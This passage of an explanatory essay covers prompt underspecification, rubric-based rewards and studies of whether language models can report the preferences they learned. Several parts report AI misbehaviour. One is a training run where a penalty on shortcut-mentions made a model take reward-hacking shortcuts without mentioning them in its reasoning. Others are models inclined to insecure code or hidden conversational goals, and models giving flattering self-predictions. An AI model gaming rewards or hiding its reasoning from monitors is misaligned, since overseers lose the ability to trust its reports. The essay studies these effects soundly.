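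When a company updated its model, large drops in performance were also almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left out as for those it stated. One update to GPT-4o, for example, made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

The models followed each requirement less reliably as the list grew, with accuracy falling by up to 19%, so writing everything down didn't solve the problem. People also seem to be poor judges of what they need to say, since the models met 65.2% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from real prompts without being told. These models are now old, and newer ones can probably follow longer lists.

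Sometimes the information missing from a request is available elsewhere. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), only 23.3% of the requirements for a set of tasks could be inferred from the request, while 95.5% could be traced to the surrounding material. The model tended to overlook requirements in that material, but when the researchers told it to extract them first, it found 94.4% of those in a hidden list. An engineer could give the model the old specification and the customer's complaints, and ask it to list the requirements before it designs anything.

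If a request leaves out necessary information, the model may not indicate that anything is missing. One way to detect an incomplete request is to run it several times and see whether the answers differ. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tried this on programming tasks with details removed. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test, ten attempts produced programs that all behaved the same way. An engineer who asked ten times for a pump bracket and got ten aluminium ones might wrongly conclude that the request had determined the metal.

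### Letting the model ask

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that users rarely know which facts a model lacks. A natural remedy is for the model to ask. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared having a model ask people questions with having them write out what they want. The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others answered questions from GPT-4, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about particular examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements of new cases.

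Answering questions led to better predictions than writing paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven if speed of improvement also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs for every subject, although the bread study was too small to be conclusive. People generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and often less.

For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. They had presumably not thought of universities, and a single question about a .edu address would have revealed this omission.

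Questions might also give people ideas they didn't already have, as a master list of objectives might. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the final judgements of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had written a paragraph. They found no sign that the questions had changed people's preferences.

Having models ask users questions has also helped in newer tests. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) generated lists of what users should specify for each kind of task, then had models ask for whatever was missing. On programming tasks with details removed, the share of correct first attempts rose by 33 percentage points. Without information from the user, the researchers could barely reduce the harm done by incomplete prompts.

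In these tasks, someone had hidden the right answer. A designer who can't say what makes a chair look dependable may not be able to answer the model's questions either, though questions about particular chairs should be easier than open-ended ones.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, for grading work. Teachers have long used rubrics, and AI developers now use them to train models on tasks that no program can mark right or wrong. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, describes how breaking quality into separate criteria makes such tasks easier to check.

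The engineering rubrics in *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) are among the most precise. They cover 101 design tasks with 473 graded items, and each task is worth 100 points. When the task is to design a controller, such as one that keeps a tank at a set temperature, software simulates the design and measures how quickly it responds, how far it overshoots the target and how close it is to becoming unstable. A controller that is stable but meets only some of the performance requirements might get 20 points. Reviewers checked that each task description was complete and that at least one design could meet all of that task's requirements.

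Engineers can write this kind of description, at least for tasks that a simulator can score. By contrast, a coursework rubric in *An LLM-Powered Assessment Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) For Higher Education* (2026) gives 25% of the marks for design approach, with the top grade for a "logical, innovative, and well-structured design process". The weight is exact, but the marker still has to decide what counts as innovative, so part of the standard can remain tacit.

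Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, using a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question. One version of the reward was

r = (w1·c1 + w2·c2 + ... + wk·ck) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wk)

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w was 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. In the other version, an AI judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

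The single rating worked better overall, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as potentially brittle. A bracket shows one way they can fail. Suppose the rubric has an essential criterion (the bracket lasts 600,000 cycles), an important one (it weighs under 0.8 kg), an optional one (it uses standard bolts) and a mistake to avoid (sharp inside corners). A bracket that meets everything except the essential criterion scores

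(0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 = 0.66

while one that lasts 600,000 cycles but fails the other three scores only 0.34. The formula treats "essential" as a slightly larger weight, but a judge that understands the word can give the first bracket a very low rating. A person could fix the formula by making the criterion a pass mark.

The researchers also compared ways of producing the rubrics, using a medical test that grades answers by physicians' criteria.

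| How the AI judge rated answers during training | Score on the medical test |
|---|---|
| Without a rubric | 23.9% |
| By comparison with a good answer | 31.7% |
| With a model's rubric | 32.0% |
| With a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| With a model's rubric, based on a good answer | 35.9% |

The experts' written rubrics helped, so the experts had put a useful part of their standard into words. A model wrote rubrics about as well as the experts did if it had a good answer to work from. The test somewhat favours training with rubrics because it is scored with one, but this training also improved results on multiple-choice science questions.

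### Criteria that change during grading

A rubric is most useful for training if it is finished before the training starts, but people may not be able to do that, because they work out their criteria partly by grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine professionals grade a language model's output while building automatic checks for it. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and some reinterpreted criteria they had already written. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

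As with the train designer, it is hard to tell whether the graders developed new standards or noticed ones they already held. Either way, a rubric written on the first day would have been incomplete, and early grades might not match later ones.

Careful developers revise their rubrics. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of expert-level work, a language model drafted each rubric from the task and an expert's answer. Experts then rewrote the rubric, which usually had 15 to 40 items, and at least one other expert reviewed it. A reviewer can spot a vague criterion by reading the list, but to find a missing one, it would help to look for poor answers that still meet every criterion. NACA's engineers similarly compared their draft requirements with pilots' opinions of real aircraft.

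### Whether better models will close the gap

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and care. It kept firm boundaries but dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that more capable models need judgement for situations that instructions don't cover.

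The revision may be an admission that detailed rules never captured good style, or the rules may have become unnecessary, as many of the requirements in Yang and colleagues' real prompts were. A new employee needs more instructions than someone who has been at the company for ten years, even if the company's goals are the same. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the revision doesn't show how well the shorter guidance works.

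Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are less optimistic about goals that are hard to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that AI performs better on tasks with verifiable results than on open-ended ones, and that the gap is growing. If so, an AI system may soon be excellent at designing a light, strong bracket while improving much more slowly at designing a chair that looks dependable.

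Others expect better models to narrow this gap because they will understand more of what people leave out, and some evidence supports this. In Yang and colleagues' tests, o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, met about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than an open model without that training. Rubrics also let developers train models on work they previously couldn't score automatically.

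Better models should help most with knowledge that many people share. Any competent engineer knows that an aircraft bracket should be light, and a good enough model will have learned this too. Guessing whether a particular airline would pay $10 or $40 to save a kilogram is much harder. The model would have to find the figure in the airline's documents or get it from someone there. If the airline has never set a figure, somebody there will have to choose one before anyone can write it down.

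## Whether AI systems can describe what they optimise

An airline could let an AI model choose brackets for its aircraft without ever having decided what saving a kilogram is worth. The model's choices would then imply a value for each kilogram saved. An engineer could estimate that value by fitting a reward function to a few hundred choices. Asking the model would be much quicker, but its answer would help only if it matched the value implied by its choices.

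Researchers can check a model's description of what it optimises more directly than a person's, because they can train the model to choose by weights they picked. They then know roughly what a correct description would be. They never know a person's true weights, so they can only compare the person's description with weights fitted to that person's choices.

### Macbeth chooses a condo

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They used 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. He chose whichever condo scored higher on a weighted sum like the bracket formula.

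The researchers then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 5,000 examples that showed the characters' choices but never the weights. Afterwards the models chose between new options on each character's behalf. The weights fitted to those choices correlated with the random weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so both models had learned the preferences fairly well.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to say how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table gives the correlation between these reports and the fitted weights.

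| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar choices, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Unfamiliar choices, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

So the models could partly report weights that they had learned only from examples. The correlation of 0.54 is modest, since the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. To train the models to report their weights, the researchers showed them the correct weights for half of the characters. They tested the models on the other half, so the models could not repeat answers they had seen.

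The unfamiliar choices involved new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and the models relied on whatever preferences they already attributed to those characters. This time the self-report training used the correct weights for all 100 original characters. It also helped the models report on the new characters, which suggests that it taught something more general than those 100 sets of weights. But common sense about cereal could shape both the choices and the reports, and the training may partly have taught the models how to use the answer scale.

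Plunkett and colleagues compare their results with the correlation of about 0.80 in the human study of rental homes. The comparison is rough, because about half of the people in that study had only one attribute to report, while the models' weights were spread evenly over the whole scale.

### Tendencies that nobody named

Earlier in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to have broader tendencies, such as taking risks, and found that the models could describe these tendencies, although the training examples never did. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on models that anyone can download. They trained one model to prefer gambles, one to write insecure code, and others to steer a conversation until the other person said a secret word ("ring" or "spring").

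They then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. The answers matched the training 100% of the time for gambles, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for the two secret words. A very small change to one layer of each model, meaning one of the successive stages in its calculations, was enough to produce these results.

Bozoukov and colleagues got about the same results when they replaced the fine-tuning with a single fixed list of numbers, added to the model's internal activity for every question. This makes the self-descriptions less impressive, because a constant push towards risk could make a model both pick the gamble and answer "risk" when asked which it prefers, without the model examining its own choices.

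### Where an accurate report can come from

A model with ordinary preferences could guess its own weights fairly accurately by describing a typical buyer's, since most buyers like large condos. Plunkett and colleagues used random weights to prevent this, and the near-zero correlations for the original models show that general knowledge was little help.

A model can also work out its weights from its earlier answers. If it has just chosen the lighter bracket ten times, anyone reading the conversation can tell that it favours low mass. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked for choices and weights in separate conversations.

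Another control compares a model's reports about itself with what an outsider could infer. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did this better than other models trained on the same data. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a report isn't introspection if a third party could infer the same thing as easily. For example, a model might correctly report that its temperature (a setting for how random its output is) is high, but another model could judge that from the text.

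Other researchers have explained some apparent successes without assuming that models can introspect. In one earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal activity. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that simple classifiers could predict those labels just as well from the input text alone.

Even with random weights and separate conversations, an accurate report may be a side effect of training. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes how training could change a model's choices and also teach it a matching description that doesn't depend on those choices. Singh and colleagues note that such stored self-knowledge could explain the reports about Macbeth's condos.

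An engineer who needs one correct number today may not care where it came from. But if fuel becomes more expensive, the engineer might retrain the model to put more weight on mass. If the description was only a by-product of the old training, the retrained model might choose lighter brackets and still report the old weighting.

Some models' self-descriptions change when fine-tuning changes their behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it broadly harmful, then on data that reversed this. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original and realigned versions did. However, each round of fine-tuning could have changed the behaviour and the self-rating separately.

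### Choosing well before describing well

Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether its choices and reports share a cause. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with random weights on five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between their fitted weights and the intended ones. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), began to describe its new weights accurately. Two smaller models' reports correlated negatively with their choices, and the researchers could not explain why.

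The researchers then looked for better training settings for the largest model and followed it as it learned.

| Training steps | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model chose well long before it could accurately report how it was choosing, and its reports improved without any training in self-report. The 0.83 may be slightly high for a typical run, because the researchers picked this run from 15 partly for its accurate reports. A large model from another family, Gemma 4, learned to report accurately without this delay.

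Atkinson and colleagues next removed the effects of training from one group of layers at a time. In the accurate version of the model, the learned preferences were stored five or six layers earlier than in the inaccurate one. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the later layers to use it when producing words. In support of this, a medium-sized model that normally described its preferences poorly did much better when they trained only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers.

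The researchers also built 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each model, they estimated which internal parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting, and measured the overlap on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. The overlap averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. In another test, they switched off all but the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the training's effect on the other task remained. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of that effect.

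This is the best evidence so far that some of these reports depend on the same learned weights as the choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so an engineer could not use the method to certify a particular model. Singh and colleagues would also want evidence that the model represents its own weights as weights, which a shared cause doesn't show.

### Models that follow a rule and can't list it

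Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, found that training can make a model worse at describing itself. He trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The share of dishes that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. He also asked the model which ingredients a traditional chef would use that it would avoid. Before training, it named an average of 0.48 of the five. After training, it named 0.16 if it had learned by imitating suitable recipes, and 0.07 if it had learned from a reward for leaving the ingredients out.

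The model seems to have learned to avoid the words for the banned ingredients. Before training, it named at least one of them for 93% of dishes when Agarwal asked what a professional chef would typically use. After training with the reward, it did so for 14%. This makes it hard for the model to describe what it avoids, because saying that it avoids garlic means writing "garlic", which it now hardly ever does. The scores out of five also look worse than they are, since no chef puts all five ingredients in every dish.

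Agarwal argues that the model could still describe its behaviour in other ways, because its answers about what it would personally use predicted its recipes well. But the recipes in that test left out garlic only 19% of the time, which doesn't fit a model that obeys the ban for about 90% of dishes. It is therefore unclear how much of its behaviour the trained model could describe.

AI systems are also poor at describing behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran nine behavioural tests on 12 versions of language models, measuring, for example, how often they abandon a correct answer when the user objects. They measured these rates in many situations and asked each model to predict its own rates and those of "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' answers and behaviour predicted each model's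 behaviour.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI in general | 0.16 |
| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
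| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

In the human study, the people who chose the homes described their own weights better than observers did, but the models here had no such advantage. Asking a model about itself also made its answers more flattering. On tests of harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked the same question about AI in general. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the study could have missed a small improvement.

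These results are compatible with the ones for Macbeth's condos, because the two studies asked models for different things. Plunkett and colleagues asked for the five weights behind a narrow kind of choice, after training the models on thousands of examples. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates of behaviour across many conversations, and on some tests most of the variation was common to all models, so there was little specific to each model for it to report. An engineer's AI design tool probably falls somewhere between these cases. Having the tool choose from each of 50 pairs of brackets and fitting weights to its choices would be a better check than asking for its priorities.

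### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers could read it to see what a model is trying to achieve. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how training can make this reasoning less useful for that purpose. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task properly) reached the written reasoning.

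According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Counting words would therefore have given a very misleading picture of what the model was doing.

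In a similar run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. This shows that a model's stated reasons can fail to match its behaviour, but not that the model meant to hide anything or that written reasoning is this unreliable without a penalty.

### From trained weights to design standards

These experiments weaken the argument that designers can't state a standard because they learned it from examples rather than rules. GPT-4o learned Macbeth's weights only from examples and could still partly report them, so learning by example doesn't by itself make a standard impossible to state, at least when the standard is simple.

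A system can use a set of weights well while describing them badly. This was true of the clinicians who judged intelligence from inkblots and of Qwen3 after 1,000 steps, but the causes may differ. Nobody has shown that designers store their preferences too late in processing to describe them, and a brain isn't organised like a language model.

Training improved models' self-reports, so designers might also improve with feedback. A designer could judge 40 brackets, write down the weights they think they used, and compare them with the weights fitted to their judgements. But Plunkett and colleagues could give their models the right answers because they had chosen how much weight the models gave each attribute. A designer would have only the fitted estimates, which could be wrong if the designer doesn't judge by weighting each attribute and adding up the results.

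A learned choice rule is also far simpler than most design standards. It has five attributes, each with a name and a number, and the researchers list all five whenever they ask a model for the weights. No objective can therefore be forgotten, lack a measure, or emerge only partway through the task.

A harder test would be closer to Schön's student with the sugar bowl. Researchers could train a model to choose between pictures of chairs by a proportion nobody has named, then ask it to explain its choices. If it cited the colour or the armrests, they would know it was wrong, whereas Schön could only suspect this of his student.
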